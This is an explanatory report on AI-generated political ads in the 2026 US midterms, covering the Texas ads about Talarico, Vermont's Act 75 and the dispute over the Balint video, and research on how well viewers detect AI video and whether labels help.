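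Paxton's Bible ad, released in September, combines its elements even more closely. In it, Talarico's version of Genesis opens with a nonbinary God, who soon says "Let there be six genders", and Talarico draws the crowned self-portrait in crayon across an open Bible.

Reporters described the ad's words differently. Dale Leal wrote that the video quotes remarks Talarico did make and moves them into an unbelievable setting. Shuham called them out-of-context quotes, and Rogelberg called the result "a fabricated monologue". Each of them has a point, because the ad builds an invented speech from real remarks. In 2021, during arguments in the Texas legislature over transgender athletes, Talarico did say that God is nonbinary and that there are six biological sexes, but not in the cadence of Genesis. Changing "sexes" to "genders" also turns a remark about biology into one about identity, and adding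 "let there be" turns it into a command.

By showing Talarico crossing out Genesis and drawing himself in a crown, the scene adds the accusation that he is replacing scripture with himself. A theologically liberal Christian who says that God is nonbinary is interpreting scripture, though in a way many Texans would dislike. The ad can convey that Talarico, a Presbyterian seminarian, holds the Bible in contempt even if nobody thinks he really defaced one.

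Talarico responded to the ad in two ways. He told voters that his opponents "are lying about a candidate in this race", and said that he had tried to ban AI deepfakes through legislation because they mislead people. On Instagram he joked that his opponents had no real attacks and so were "firing up their data centers" to make fake ones, and that even the most advanced AI could not have come up with Paxton's actual scandals. He was asking voters to see the ad both as a fraud and as a bad joke. These are different views, but he could reasonably give both because the ad has elements of each.

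Some campaigns have tried to set rules for themselves. A spokesperson for a candidate named Wall acknowledged to The Texas Tribune that AI can be a deceptive weapon and listed the campaign's safeguards. The spokesperson said the campaign disclosed its use of AI in clear language, used it only to make points it could document, and cited its sources so that viewers could check them. These sensible rules would have caught the invented asides in the NRSC's ad. They might not have stopped the Schumer video, because the committee could document his words with the original interview, even though documenting his words doesn't show whether he grinned.

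### Obvious or hidden, promotional or derogatory

In *Generative Propaganda*, Madeleine Daepp of Microsoft Research and her colleagues sort such material more simply. They studied Taiwan and India, which both held national elections in 2024, and recorded 64 hours of interviews with 72 people. In Taiwan they spoke mostly to what they call "defenders", such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. In India they also interviewed "creators", people who had made such content themselves, including political consultants, influencers and advertisers.

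Their taxonomy classifies AI depictions of candidates by whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden and whether the depiction is promotional or derogatory, which gives four categories. Creators sometimes make the use of AI obvious with a watermark or label, but more often they rely on style, using pictures that are cartoonish or too glossy to be real. The boxing video is obvious and promotional, and "Love Shack" is obvious and derogatory. An unlabeled, believable video of an opponent confessing to a crime, which is what most people fear when they hear "deepfake", would be hidden and derogatory. A candidate's speech improved with a voice generator without disclosure would be hidden and promotional.

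The defenders saw relatively few of the hidden, derogatory deepfakes they had mostly expected. Nilesh Christopher, a technology reporter, told the researchers that people in India were using deepfakes for voter outreach and political memes, although everyone had predicted a "scorched earth future". Many of the depictions praised their subjects.

The Indian creators had practical reasons for making the AI obvious. They wanted to persuade people, and a fake that viewers recognize can still do that, with less legal and reputational risk to its maker. On this account, the main restraint on deception was social, because the tools were good enough to fool people but the creators had something to lose if they were caught.

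This finding should be discounted somewhat, because consultants who deceive voters are unlikely to say so to a researcher from Microsoft, even when promised anonymity. The team also found many of its interviewees through other interviewees, and one researcher did all the coding. The defenders, who had no motive to flatter the industry, also reported few deceptive deepfakes, which gives the finding some support. But they too would have missed any fake that fooled everyone.

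The explanation only partly applies to the United States. Paxton's campaign and the NRSC labeled their ads, and the Wall campaign's safeguards closely resemble the reasoning of the Indian creators. But American sponsors face no federal labeling rule, and a super PAC has less of a reputation to protect than a candidate does. If people disclose AI because they fear the consequences, we would expect many American ads to leave it undisclosed, and most of the ads on Wesleyan's list had no disclaimer. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because many of those ads may have been recognizable without a label.

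The taxonomy also fits some of the American ads poorly. One of its two questions is whether the use of AI is obvious, but in the Brown ad the skit is obvious and the synthetic face may not be. In the "dramatic reading," a faint watermark reveals the use of AI, but the invented asides are hidden among the real tweets. Calling that ad "obvious" because of the watermark would overlook its most misleading feature. The two questions suited Indian campaign memes, but classifying an American attack ad requires at least a third, about whose words the audience is hearing.

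Daepp and colleagues think the attention to realistic fakes is misplaced. They see more danger in AI making propaganda more efficient. A propagandist can reword one message hundreds of times so that the copies look like the opinions of separate people, a practice the researchers call "AIPasta". AI also makes it easier to translate a message or tailor it to a small audience. None of this would show up in a count of television ads.

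### Did campaigns use AI mostly to attack?

Accounts differ on whether campaigns used AI mainly to attack opponents. Caldwell wrote in March that campaigns used deepfakes to amplify endorsements from allies as well as to attack opponents. The Washington Examiner wrote in June that campaigns used AI "almost exclusively" in attack ads, often to show opponents saying or doing something embarrassing. Three months later, Brumfiel (2026), in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere*, reported that many candidates were also using it to boost their own image.

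Part of the difference probably comes from where people looked. The Tech Policy Press analysis of deepfakes from the 2024 presidential election found more that flattered their subjects than unrealistic ones that attacked them. Those deepfakes were largely pictures and clips that circulated online, where supporters make images of people they admire. Attacks have always made up a large share of paid campaign advertising, and they lead to complaints, police reports and newspaper articles in a way that AI videos making a candidate look a little more heroic do not.

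Campaigns also have a practical reason to use AI on opponents. A campaign can film its own candidate whenever it likes, so it has little need for a synthetic version, but it can't get an opponent to read his old tweets on camera. AI supplies footage for attack ads that campaigns couldn't get before, while for positive ads it mostly saves the cost of a film crew. One would therefore expect the conspicuous deepfakes to be hostile and the flattering uses to be less visible, which fits both the Examiner's impression and Brumfiel's.

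### How many were meant to deceive?

The evidence on this range comes mainly from 2024. More than three-quarters of the deepfakes in the Tech Policy Press analysis were unrealistic. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, cited by Daepp and colleagues, examined 78 cases of AI use in elections that year and found no deceptive intent in about half. The figures differ partly because the first measures realism and the second measures intent. A candidate can use a realistic AI video to deliver his own speech in another language without deceiving anyone, while crude videos can still be used to lie.

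The share of deepfakes counted as deceptive also depends on how researchers define the term. Daepp and colleagues point out that some researchers use "deepfake" only for believable fakes, while others use it for anything made with generative AI. Databases that use the broader definition include many consensual and harmless examples, which lowers the deceptive share. A low percentage may therefore reflect a broad definition as much as honest campaigning.

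Wesleyan has the best list of 2026 ads, but its published totals sort them by party, spending and disclaimer, not by realism or intent. The disclaimer figures are a poor substitute, because some unlabeled ads contain nothing worse than an AI-generated handshake, while the labeled ones include the Bible ad, which Talarico calls a lie. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) similarly distinguished Spencer Pratt's cartoonish videos in Los Angeles from deepfakes that viewers might believe, a difference that a count of labels would not show either.

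Of the seven videos in the table, only the two from the NRSC show an event that a viewer could easily accept as real. The others are a cartoon, a boxing match, a skit, a show tune and a man rewriting the Bible. Reporters chose these ads because they were striking, so quieter fabrications are less likely to be among them. The table therefore can't show what fraction of all the ads were deceptive.

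It is also unclear what an ad-maker would have to intend. The NRSC could say that it labeled the "dramatic reading" and used real tweets, so it never meant anyone to think that Talarico had sat for the video. That may well be true, but the ad also included invented asides. A more useful test is whether an ad would lose its force if every viewer knew exactly which parts were made up. "Love Shack" would lose none of its force, and the Brown ad almost none. The singing Talarico would lose some if viewers learned that the position in the lyrics was not quite his. The aside "This one is touching" would lose all of its force, because viewers who knew that a scriptwriter had made it up would learn only what the scriptwriter wanted people to think of Talarico.

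## Were Vermont's AI ads clearly fake?

Vermont officials had to apply a law that partly depended on whether an AI ad was clearly fake. The state attorney general suspected that an AI video of a congresswoman broke the law, and the congresswoman said it deceived voters, but a federal judge thought the video was ridiculous. By October, AI ads had spread to other Vermont races, and a local newspaper called them "clearly fakes".

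### What Act 75 required

The law began with a hard-to-spot AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice. Before the 2024 New Hampshire presidential primary, thousands of voters got calls in which the voice discouraged them from voting. Kinzel (2025), in *Vermont Senate votes for AI disclosure in political campaign ads*, reported that the calls had heightened concern about deceptive AI as Vermont's senators took up a bill. Senator Brian Collamore said legislative lawyers had warned that a ban would attract more First Amendment objections, so the senators chose a disclosure rule.

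Governor Phil Scott signed the bill as Act 75 on March 5, 2026. The act, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to the use of synthetic media in elections* (2026), applies to anyone who knowingly distributes "deceptive and fraudulent synthetic media" without a disclosure in the 90 days before an election. Synthetic media means images, audio or video of a person that someone has created or deliberately manipulated with digital technology. To be "deceptive and fraudulent", it must appear to a reasonable person to be a "realistic representation" and must either injure a candidate's reputation or be an attempt to influence the election unduly by giving voters materially false information.

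The required notice is stronger than the ones on the Texas ads. It must stay on screen for the whole video and state that the video "depicts speech or conduct that did not occur". Unlike Ken Paxton's notice, it covers speech as well as pictures. The fine for a first violation is at most $1,000.

Much depends on the word "realistic", which legislators chose after trying other wording. In an earlier print of the bill, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to the use of synthetic media in elections* (2025), one draft of the test was whether a reasonable person would take the item for "an authentic recording", and another used "an authentic representation". Someone who knows that a video is invented won't take it for an authentic recording but may still find the face and voice realistic, so the final wording seems to cover more. It doesn't make clear whether the picture or the event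 has to be realistic, and the birthday-party ad against Sherrod Brown raises the same problem.

The act exempts "deceptive and fraudulent" media that is satire or parody, so legislators evidently thought that a video could look realistic to a reasonable person and still be a joke. The maker of a clearly fake ad could therefore argue that it is not realistic enough for the act to cover or, failing that, that it is satire.

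### The video of Becca Balint

On June 7, Hank Poitras posted a 49-second AI video about Becca Balint, the Democrat who holds Vermont's only seat in the US House. Poitras lives in Brattleboro and is known online as "Planet Hank", mostly for filming arrests.

The Burlington newspaper Seven Days described the video two days later. A likeness of Balint stands in front of the Statehouse and announces, "Straws are banned, and if those farmers don't like it, they can leave." She adds that Vermont is her state and she decides what happens there. A likeness of Mark Coester, a logger who was running in the Republican primary for her seat, wags a finger at her and tells her to go back to New Jersey. He then climbs into an excavator, scoops her up as she screams and drops her into a dumpster, while a narrator asks viewers to help Vermont "take out the trash". The video had no AI disclaimer.

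Coester told Seven Days that he hadn't made or paid for the video but had shared it as soon as he saw it. "I think he did a great job. Hilarious!" he said. He called it obvious satire and denied that it was a deepfake or that it tried to show anyone saying something they hadn't. His denial is wrong because Balint never said any of those lines, which makes the video a deepfake as well as a parody.

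Balint called the video an example of AI being "used to deceive voters" and said that free speech did not extend to "impersonation and deception". The impersonation is plain, but Balint offered no evidence that the video deceived anyone. It had 841 views at the time.

About a week later, Balint made a more careful argument in an interview with Bradley (2026), *Vermont Congresswoman Becca Balint discusses issues including an AI video using her*. She called the video "AI slop" and said that the invented lines would leave people with "an impression that is absolutely not true". A viewer might laugh at the excavator and still think that Balint had once been rude about farmers. The line about Vermont being her state is too villainous to pass for a real remark. The line about straws is also exaggerated, but it sounds more like a hostile paraphrase of something a politician might have said. It might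 lose some of its force if every viewer knew exactly which parts were invented, while the dumpster scene would lose none.

Reactions did not divide neatly along party lines. Paul Dame, the state Republican chair, said that Coester and Balint had both "disqualified themselves" from representing Vermont in Washington, according to WAMC's *Vermont GOP chair chastises Republican House candidate* (2026). Matt Birong, a Democratic state representative whose committee had passed the disclosure bill, called the video "bonkers" and said it was definitely the type of content that legislators had in mind. Those two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because the act doesn't cover a video so bonkers that no reasonable person would find it realistic.

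### The investigation and the injunction

Coester said the law did not apply because the video wasn't a political ad, he was running for federal rather than state office, and the 90 days had not begun, since he and Balint were in different primaries. The text of the act gives these arguments little support, and satire was a much better defense. The act covers synthetic media in general, makes no exception for federal candidates, and counts the 90 days back from "an election in Vermont". The primary on August 11 was 65 days away.

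On June 12, the office of Attorney General Charity Clark, a Democrat, sent Poitras a civil investigative demand about the video of a woman in a dumpster. Such a demand is a formal order to answer questions before any case has been filed. Seven Days reported that the office asked whether he had made the video himself, which AI tools and prompts he had used, and whether he had meant it to look realistic. The letter warned of possible criminal prosecution, as the act requires every such notice to do. Clark's office said it would end the investigation if Poitras brought the video into compliance, which probably meant adding a caption.

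Poitras sued instead. His lawyer, Brady Toensing, a former vice chair of the state Republican Party, filed the case in federal court on July 8, two days before the deadline to respond. *Content creator 'Planet Hank' sues Vermont attorney general over AI video probe* (Robinson, 2026) quotes the suit's main factual claim, that "no one, but a very young child or an unusually gullible person" would think the video real. As evidence, the suit cites the French-style beret that Balint wears on her way into the dumpster. This is a strong argument about the scene, but it doesn't cover the words she speaks beforehand.

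The suit also challenged the act itself, arguing that it is too broad, barely explains what counts as injury to a reputation, and might cover videos that make true but unflattering statements. The last point has some merit, because the part of the definition about a candidate's reputation does not mention falsehood. Only the part about influencing an election does. An AI likeness that read out a candidate's real but embarrassing remarks, as in the Republican ad showing Chuck Schumer, might therefore need the notice. The notice would tell viewers that the speech "did not occur", which would be misleading because the remarks were real, even though the performance was fabricated.

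Poitras's claim of political bias is weaker. He pointed out that Clark and Balint are both Democrats, and that the office mentioned Balint in its questions but not Coester, whose reputation might also have been hurt by a scene in which he violently discards a woman half his size. But the video ended with an appeal on Coester's behalf, and Coester thought it was hilarious, so it's not surprising that an investigation into damaged reputations focused on Balint's.

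In early September Judge William K. Sessions III granted a preliminary injunction barring Clark from investigating Poitras over the video. *Democrat AG Targeted a Content Creator for Bashing Leftist Candidate* (2026), a commentary from the conservative site Townhall reprinted by the radio station WCBM, quotes parts of his order. Sessions considered the video as a whole and found that the voiceover, "the unnatural appearances of those depicted" and the dumping of Balint contributed to its "ridiculous nature". He did not accept that protecting the election justified the investigation when the threat was "an unrealistic, satirical video", and he thought Poitras was likely to win.

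He gave the most specific account of what made any of these Vermont videos recognizable as fake. The figures looked wrong, the event was absurd and the narration sounded like a joke. Poitras's beret is a fourth clue. The beret and the dumpster come toward the end, and many people on social media scroll away before a video finishes. Someone who watched only the opening would have seen a slightly unnatural Balint being arrogant about straws outside a real building. The judge had good legal reasons to consider the whole video, but some voters probably saw only part of it.

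A preliminary injunction lasts only until the court decides the case, so Sessions did not finally rule on whether the video was exempt or whether the act is constitutional. As of mid-September the case was still open, and Coester was posting on X about upcoming discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. The reported order protects one man from investigation over one video, and Act 75 itself appears to have stayed in force, although a federal judge blocked a similar law in Montana the same month.

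### Flip Vermont Red and the candidates' own ads

Flavin reported in October that AI-made political content had become more common on Vermont social media after the injunction. Some of it came from Flip Vermont Red, a political action committee that Curtis Hier founded in September to elect more Republicans to the state legislature. Hier said the idea came from someone who wished they could "Planet Hank" Dave Wolk, an independent candidate for the state Senate. By then, Poitras's nickname had become a verb for mocking a politician with AI.

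Hier described Planet Hank, not the court, as his inspiration, though the timing suggests that the ruling may also have encouraged such material. The 90-day period before the November election had begun on August 5, so anyone other than Poitras who posted a realistic and damaging fake without the notice still took a legal risk. Satirists had less to fear, because the act had always included the exemption and a judge had now shown some willingness to apply it generously.

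The committee's first Facebook post used a real photograph of Ruth Hardy, a Democratic state senator, with text criticizing her part in overriding the governor's 2024 veto of a land-use bill. Hardy was also the first-named sponsor of the bill that became Act 75, though the post was not about that. According to the Valley News's summary of Flavin's article, the committee also used AI-generated content against Democrats such as Hardy. When a page mixes real photographs with invented images, followers have to judge each post separately, whereas they know what to expect from a page that posts only cartoons.

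By then, candidates were also making their own AI ads. *AI Political Ads Are Proliferating in Vermont, but Are Clearly Fakes* (Flanders, 2026) reported on October 21 that the technology let candidates produce ads cheaply, and that nobody had yet used it to try to convince voters that the images were real. This is the broadest published judgment of the state's AI ads, from a reporter who had covered Poitras's lawsuit and knew the arguments on both sides.

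Flanders's finding is narrower than the headline might suggest. It covers the ads' images but not the claims that go with them. It also describes what the ad-makers were trying to do, which a journalist can reasonably judge from the ads, but not how viewers understood them. Flanders was writing 13 days before the election, so his "so far" leaves out the last stretch of the campaign, when a deceptive ad would have been hardest to correct.

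### Did anyone in Vermont believe them?

Nobody appears to have measured what Vermont voters believed about any of these ads, so the competing statements about deception are opinions. Balint predicted what viewers would conclude about her, and Coester described his own amusement. Sessions watched a video and applied a legal standard based on a hypothetical "reasonable person."

The few facts about the audience do little to settle whether the ad was clearly fake. Seven Days counted 841 views in the first two days, and Robinson reported the lawsuit's figure of more than 30,000 by early July. The later figure comes from Poitras's side and may cover several platforms, but some growth is plausible after a month of news coverage. By July, many viewers had presumably come to the video through articles that called it AI-generated in the first line, which makes the audience a less useful test of whether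 people would recognize the ad as fake without being told.

Balint gave the only accounts of how voters reacted. She told Bradley that most people were "absolutely disgusted", and that a woman had stopped her on the street in Brattleboro to say she was angry and thought the video was dangerous for democracy. These people had clearly not been fooled, but they are a poor sample, because a voter who believed Balint had insulted farmers would have had no reason to sympathize with her about AI.

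Randall Harp, a philosopher at the University of Vermont, doubts that recognizing a fake is enough protection. He compared AI political content to fashion magazines. Readers know the photographs are manipulated, he told Flavin, but the images still have "a cumulative effect on the way that we think about ourselves". He added that people sometimes can't process something as satire when it "looks like reality". If he is right, the ads could have done harm, as Balint says, even if they were obvious fakes, as Flanders says.

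The comparison is reasonable, but it fits Vermont loosely. Fashion magazines change a reader's view of herself through years of similar pictures. The Balint video was a single item about someone else, and many of its viewers probably already had an opinion of her. Harp was concerned about the total volume of such content, so his argument applies better to a whole season of posts in the style of Planet Hank than to any one of them. He was also arguing by analogy. Researchers have tested in experiments whether a fake that people recognize as fake can change their opinion of a candidate, though not with these ads.

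Pollsters could have settled part of the dispute with a fairly cheap survey. They would have had to show the video, without any introduction, to Vermonters who had not heard of it, then ask whether Balint had really been dropped into a dumpster and whether she had ever told farmers to leave the state. Nearly everyone would presumably have got the first question right, but Balint's complaint depends on how they would have answered the second.

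## Can viewers tell parody and deepfake apart, and do labels help?

Viewers often fail to recognize AI-made video of someone speaking, and labels on campaign ads help only modestly. In the 2026 experiment that most closely resembled a campaign ad, people identified about half of the AI clips. Many viewers overlook labels, and those who notice an "AI generated" label still can't tell from it whether the candidate ever said the words they hear.

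A viewer can misjudge an AI ad in three ways. The first is to mistake a fake for real footage. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes a video from the campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman seeking to run against Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia. A fake Ossoff says in the video that he wouldn't know whether the government shutdown hurts farmers, because "I've only seen a farm on Instagram." Some viewers may have thought Ossoff recorded this.

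Viewers can also miss that a parody is a joke. Someone could know that nobody dropped Becca Balint into a dumpster and still take the Vermont video as a threat.

Viewers can also recognize that a video is AI-generated but still believe an invented quotation in it, assuming that AI has only illustrated something the candidate said elsewhere. The Instagram line could easily mislead people this way. Being good at spotting AI video only protects viewers from mistaking it for real footage.

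### How often do people recognize AI video?

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could tell real from AI-generated videos of one person addressing a camera, an audience or an interviewer, the same format as the Ossoff video. The fakes came from seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. About 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched five-second clips without sound and judged each one real or fake. They correctly identified 52.6 percent of the AI clips and 76.0 percent of the real ones.

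The volunteers caught 52.6 percent of the AI clips, which the researchers call near chance. That slightly understates the volunteers' performance, because they called only 24 percent of the real clips fake. If they had been guessing, they would have called about the same share of the AI clips fake. With equal numbers of real and AI clips, they would have been right about 64 percent of the time.

Detection rates also varied widely between generators. People caught about three-quarters of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 and Wan 2.6, but fewer than half of those from Google's Veo 3.1. They did worst on clips that a free model, LTX 2.3, had animated from a single frame of real video, catching only 25.2 percent. They called real clips fake almost exactly as often, so they effectively could not tell these clips from real ones. Campaigns can easily find a real image of an opponent to animate in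 this way.

The same volunteers caught many more of the fakes in two collections of older kinds of deepfake, such as face swaps, spotting 74.5 percent in one and 69.8 percent in the other. Their accuracy on real clips hardly changed. Since the viewers and the format were the same, this is good evidence that fully generated video is harder to spot than the deepfakes of a few years ago.

Three other recent experiments had somewhat better results. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) collected more than 48,000 judgments on AI-made footage of crises and let reviewers answer "uncertain". Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people historical, film and nature clips, with fakes made using Veo 3, LTX Video and Wan VACE. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants judged both deepfake and real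 videos.

| Experiment | What people watched | AI clips recognized | Real clips recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues | People speaking, five seconds, no sound | 52.6% | 76.0% |
| *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* | Crisis events | 60.3% | 71.9% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | History, film and nature | 57% (average of three methods) | 64% |
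| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | Deepfake and real videos | 72% | 79% |

In all four studies, people were better at recognizing real videos than at catching fakes. No simple rule predicts which fakes are easy to catch. In Sarfraz and colleagues' study, viewers caught 79 percent of the clips that AI had animated from a still image and 43 percent of those it had made from a text description. In DF26 the order was reversed for the three generators that worked both ways, and people caught about 35 percent of the clips made from an image and 47 percent of those made from text.

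*Is this real?* reports a wider range of accuracy in older studies of deepfake videos, from 58 to 89 percent. Still pictures of faces were harder to judge. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) found nine studies that measured how well people recognize realistic fake faces, and in many of them untrained people did little better than chance.

Few experiments have used politicians. DF26 took most of its official statements from a collection of clips of politicians and other public figures, but the researchers did not use the four commercial generators to fake these clips because of the platform's rules. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) cites a study of political deepfakes with sound, in which participants did only slightly better than chance, even with warnings or incentives.

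Viewers of the muted clips in DF26 could not use sound to judge them, but sound may not help much with a well-made fake. In *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico*, a CNN report from March, Dale quotes Hany Farid, a professor of digital forensics at Berkeley, on the NRSC's "dramatic reading" ad. Farid noticed a slight mismatch between sound and picture, but said the face and voice were very good and doubted that most people would immediately know it was fake.

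People also can't tell when they have misjudged a video. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, participants took 108 of 390 deepfakes for real, yet they were almost exactly as confident about the deepfakes as about the real videos. This makes surveys hard to interpret. In October, Rafferty (2026) reported in *Scripps News poll* that 43 percent of voters said AI ads had fooled them during the campaign. That figure leaves out anyone who was fooled and never found out, and it may include people who were confused for only a few seconds. Still, the poll suggests that many voters were fooled, at least briefly.

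### Test subjects and television viewers

Nearly everyone in these experiments was looking for fakes. The volunteers in DF26 were asked to judge whether each clip was real and could replay it up to ten times. Someone half-watching television while making dinner isn't checking whether footage of a senator is real.

The little evidence there is suggests that people don't automatically react differently to AI video than to real video. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) tracked the eyes of 40 people who watched either normally or while trying to detect AI. Their gaze patterns did not differ between real and AI videos. However, the clips showed physical scenes without faces, and people may be more sensitive to a face that moves oddly.

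Television viewers have some advantages over people in the experiments. An ad usually lasts much longer than five seconds, which gives errors more time to appear, and it airs repeatedly. Viewers also know that political ads are hostile, and many will already know the candidate's face and voice. But a campaign can generate dozens of takes and broadcast only the best one, and the ads of September and October could have come from newer software than anything in DF26. On balance, the experiments probably overstate how often voters noticed a lifelike fake, though they are little help in judging ads like "Love Shack", which are obviously fake without close inspection.

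### Missing the joke and believing the words

Participants in the recognition experiments chose between "real" and "AI-generated", so the experiments didn't test whether anyone understood a parody as a parody. Someone could answer every question correctly without realizing that a video was meant to be funny.

Many of the midterm ads were obvious parody. Jackson (2026), in *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it*, found that Michigan was getting over-the-top satire instead of the believable fakes its legislators had feared. One video made a Senate candidate look muscular, and another showed a candidate for governor chasing Democrats with a tractor.

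A Virginia ad that Reuters described is harder to judge. The Republican committee of Loudoun County took real footage of Governor Abigail Spanberger responding to Trump's State of the Union address and cut in AI video of her promising "commie socialist Marxism" and "gun grabs". No Democratic governor would describe her own program like that, so viewers can recognize the parody from the wording. But the setting is real, and viewers who already think Spanberger is a socialist may hear an unusually frank admission if they also mistake the AI video for real footage.

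A viewer has to know the candidate's record to recognize an invented quotation. Tuquero checked several Citizens for Sanity ads about Talarico. In one, Talarico rolls out a mat reading "Everybody is welcome" in front of a border fence while men with tattoos and guns cheer. He had said that the southern border should have a giant welcome mat "and a lock on the door", but the ad left out the lock. The group's *Sound of Music* parody has him singing in favor of changing the gender of "all your offspring", but in an interview on June 8 he said he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors.

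A viewer could immediately recognize both videos as AI and still be misled about Talarico's views. The welcome mat is particularly effective because part of it is true. Anyone who looked up the quotation would find that he did talk about a welcome mat, and might not check further.

### Do viewers notice disclaimers?

In 2024, Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues at New York University tested AI disclaimers on about 1,000 people. Brennen described the experiment in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). Participants watched two ads for fictional candidates in fictional county commission races, set in real districts. Some ads carried the label Michigan law requires, some carried Florida's, and some had no label.

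Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* reported that as many as 37 percent of participants recalled no wording about AI. This may overstate how many missed the label, because the Michigan text doesn't mention AI. It says that the video has been "manipulated" and "depicts speech or conduct that did not occur". People who read that label mostly guessed that the makers had used something like ordinary video editing. Still, the participants had agreed to watch two ads and answer questions about them, and Brennen has since told Jackson that voters typically don't notice disclaimers.

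The type size of a disclaimer matters a good deal. The American Association of Political Consultants Foundation tested disclaimers on a mock ad for mayor. According to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, many viewers missed the disclaimer when it was in small type. When it was larger, they noticed it and trusted the ad less.

The best evidence on label timing comes from commercial advertising. TV Technology's *Study* describes a test by the research company MediaScience with 900 American viewers. Compared with an unlabeled ad, a text label in the first three seconds raised awareness that AI had made the ad by 28 percent, and text that stayed up throughout raised it by 36 percent. An icon had the least effect, although 42 percent of viewers preferred it. A brief text label can therefore have most of the effect of a permanent one, provided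 viewers are looking when it appears.

### What a label changes

Labels somewhat lower belief among viewers who notice them. In two experiments in late 2023, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI images (*Labeling AI-generated media online*, 2025). Some people saw the post with a warning label and others without one. After an unrelated task, they rated how much they believed the claim the image seemed to support.

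Every label reduced belief, but in the first experiment a plain "AI-generated" label reduced it by only 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for a "manipulated" label. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small.) In the second experiment, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34. The plain AI label had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the post.

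The second experiment also measured the image's credibility separately. Labels lowered it by 0.34 standard deviations and lowered belief in the claim by 0.25. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but the results suggest that some people discounted the image without fully discounting the claim. This is much like believing an invented quotation while knowing that the video is fake.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, found an even smaller benefit. They showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union news posts that paired true or false claims with AI images or ordinary photographs. When a false claim came with an AI image, people had an 84.9 percent chance of judging the claim false if the image was labeled and an 82.1 percent chance if it wasn't. Most people recognized the false claims even without a label,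 so there was little room for labels to improve their judgments.

Labels may do nothing when a message doesn't depend on the picture being real. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested written arguments on four policy issues, including drug imports and pay for college athletes. Telling readers that AI wrote the arguments did not make them less persuasive. This makes sense, because the merit of a policy argument doesn't depend on who wrote it. A label probably wouldn't weaken the birthday-party ad against Sherrod Brown either. It should do more to weaken a fake confession, because a confession is evidence against a candidate only if the candidate really made it.

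Daniel Schiff, a Purdue professor who has studied thousands of deepfakes, told Reuters that research suggests disclaimers don't stop false ads from persuading voters. That claim is slightly stronger than Wittenberg and colleagues' results support, but deepfakes can still influence people after a warning, as the title of *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* indicates.

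Labels can also hurt an ad's sponsor without helping its target. In the New York University experiment, viewers of an unlabeled attack ad rated the attacker and the target about equally. Viewers who saw the ad with a label rated the attacker significantly lower, but their ratings of the target were about the same. The attack may have done the target little harm for a label to undo, but the experiment can't show whether that's true without ratings from people who saw no ad.

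Most of the label effects were small, and they appeared when viewers judged candidates of their own party or of no party. Brennen's explanation is that people already thought so badly of the other side that their ratings could hardly fall further. He pointed out that the effects could still matter, because political ads rarely change anyone's vote but can affect turnout and donations among a candidate's own supporters.

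Disclosing AI use also reduces trust outside politics. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed it were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The consultants' foundation found a similar effect when it made two versions of a mock ad, one with an AI voice and AI facial expressions and one with no AI content, and put the same disclaimer on both. Approval fell sharply as soon as the disclaimer appeared, even on the ad without AI, so viewers were reacting to the disclaimer itself.

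MediaScience, by contrast, found that labels made no difference to how much people liked a commercial or the brand. Both organizations had an interest in the answer, since consultants would rather not have to use disclaimers and MediaScience has developed a platform for making AI video. But both results could easily be right. People have little reason to mind an AI-drawn dog in a pet food commercial, but the same label on a political ad suggests that somebody is lying to them.

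### Do labels make unlabeled ads seem real?

If some items carry a warning, people may assume that the rest are fine. Researchers identified this "implied truth effect" in work on fact-checking labels. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that it persists even when participants are told how the labels work.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues found something similar with AI labels. When some posts had "AI-Generated" labels, people were worse at rejecting false claims that came with ordinary photographs and more reluctant to believe true claims illustrated with labeled AI images. They seem to have treated a label as a sign that the claim was false and the lack of one as mild reassurance, although the labels only showed whether an image was AI-generated. Overall, people who saw labels were very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones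 than people who saw none, and the difference was only just statistically significant. In another group, the researchers deliberately put some labels on the wrong images, and people still relied on them.

This is a concern for the midterms because more than 70 percent of the AI campaign videos had no disclaimer, as Rogelberg reported. A voter who has learned to expect a notice on AI ads could mistake an unlabeled deepfake for real footage. But the experiment used still images with a clear label in the corner, and the researchers avoided clearly partisan posts, whereas campaign ads are partisan and already make people suspicious. Viewers also have to notice labels on some ads before a missing label can mislead them. Many of the 2026 disclaimers were faint, so the effect was probably weak.

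### The "AI generated" mark on the Talarico ad

The NRSC's "dramatic reading" runs for 85 seconds, and an AI notice is visible for almost all of it. According to Dale, the words "AI GENERATED" appear in small text in the bottom right corner for about three seconds near the start. They shrink and fade while the fake Talarico talks for more than a minute, then return slightly larger and darker for the last five seconds.

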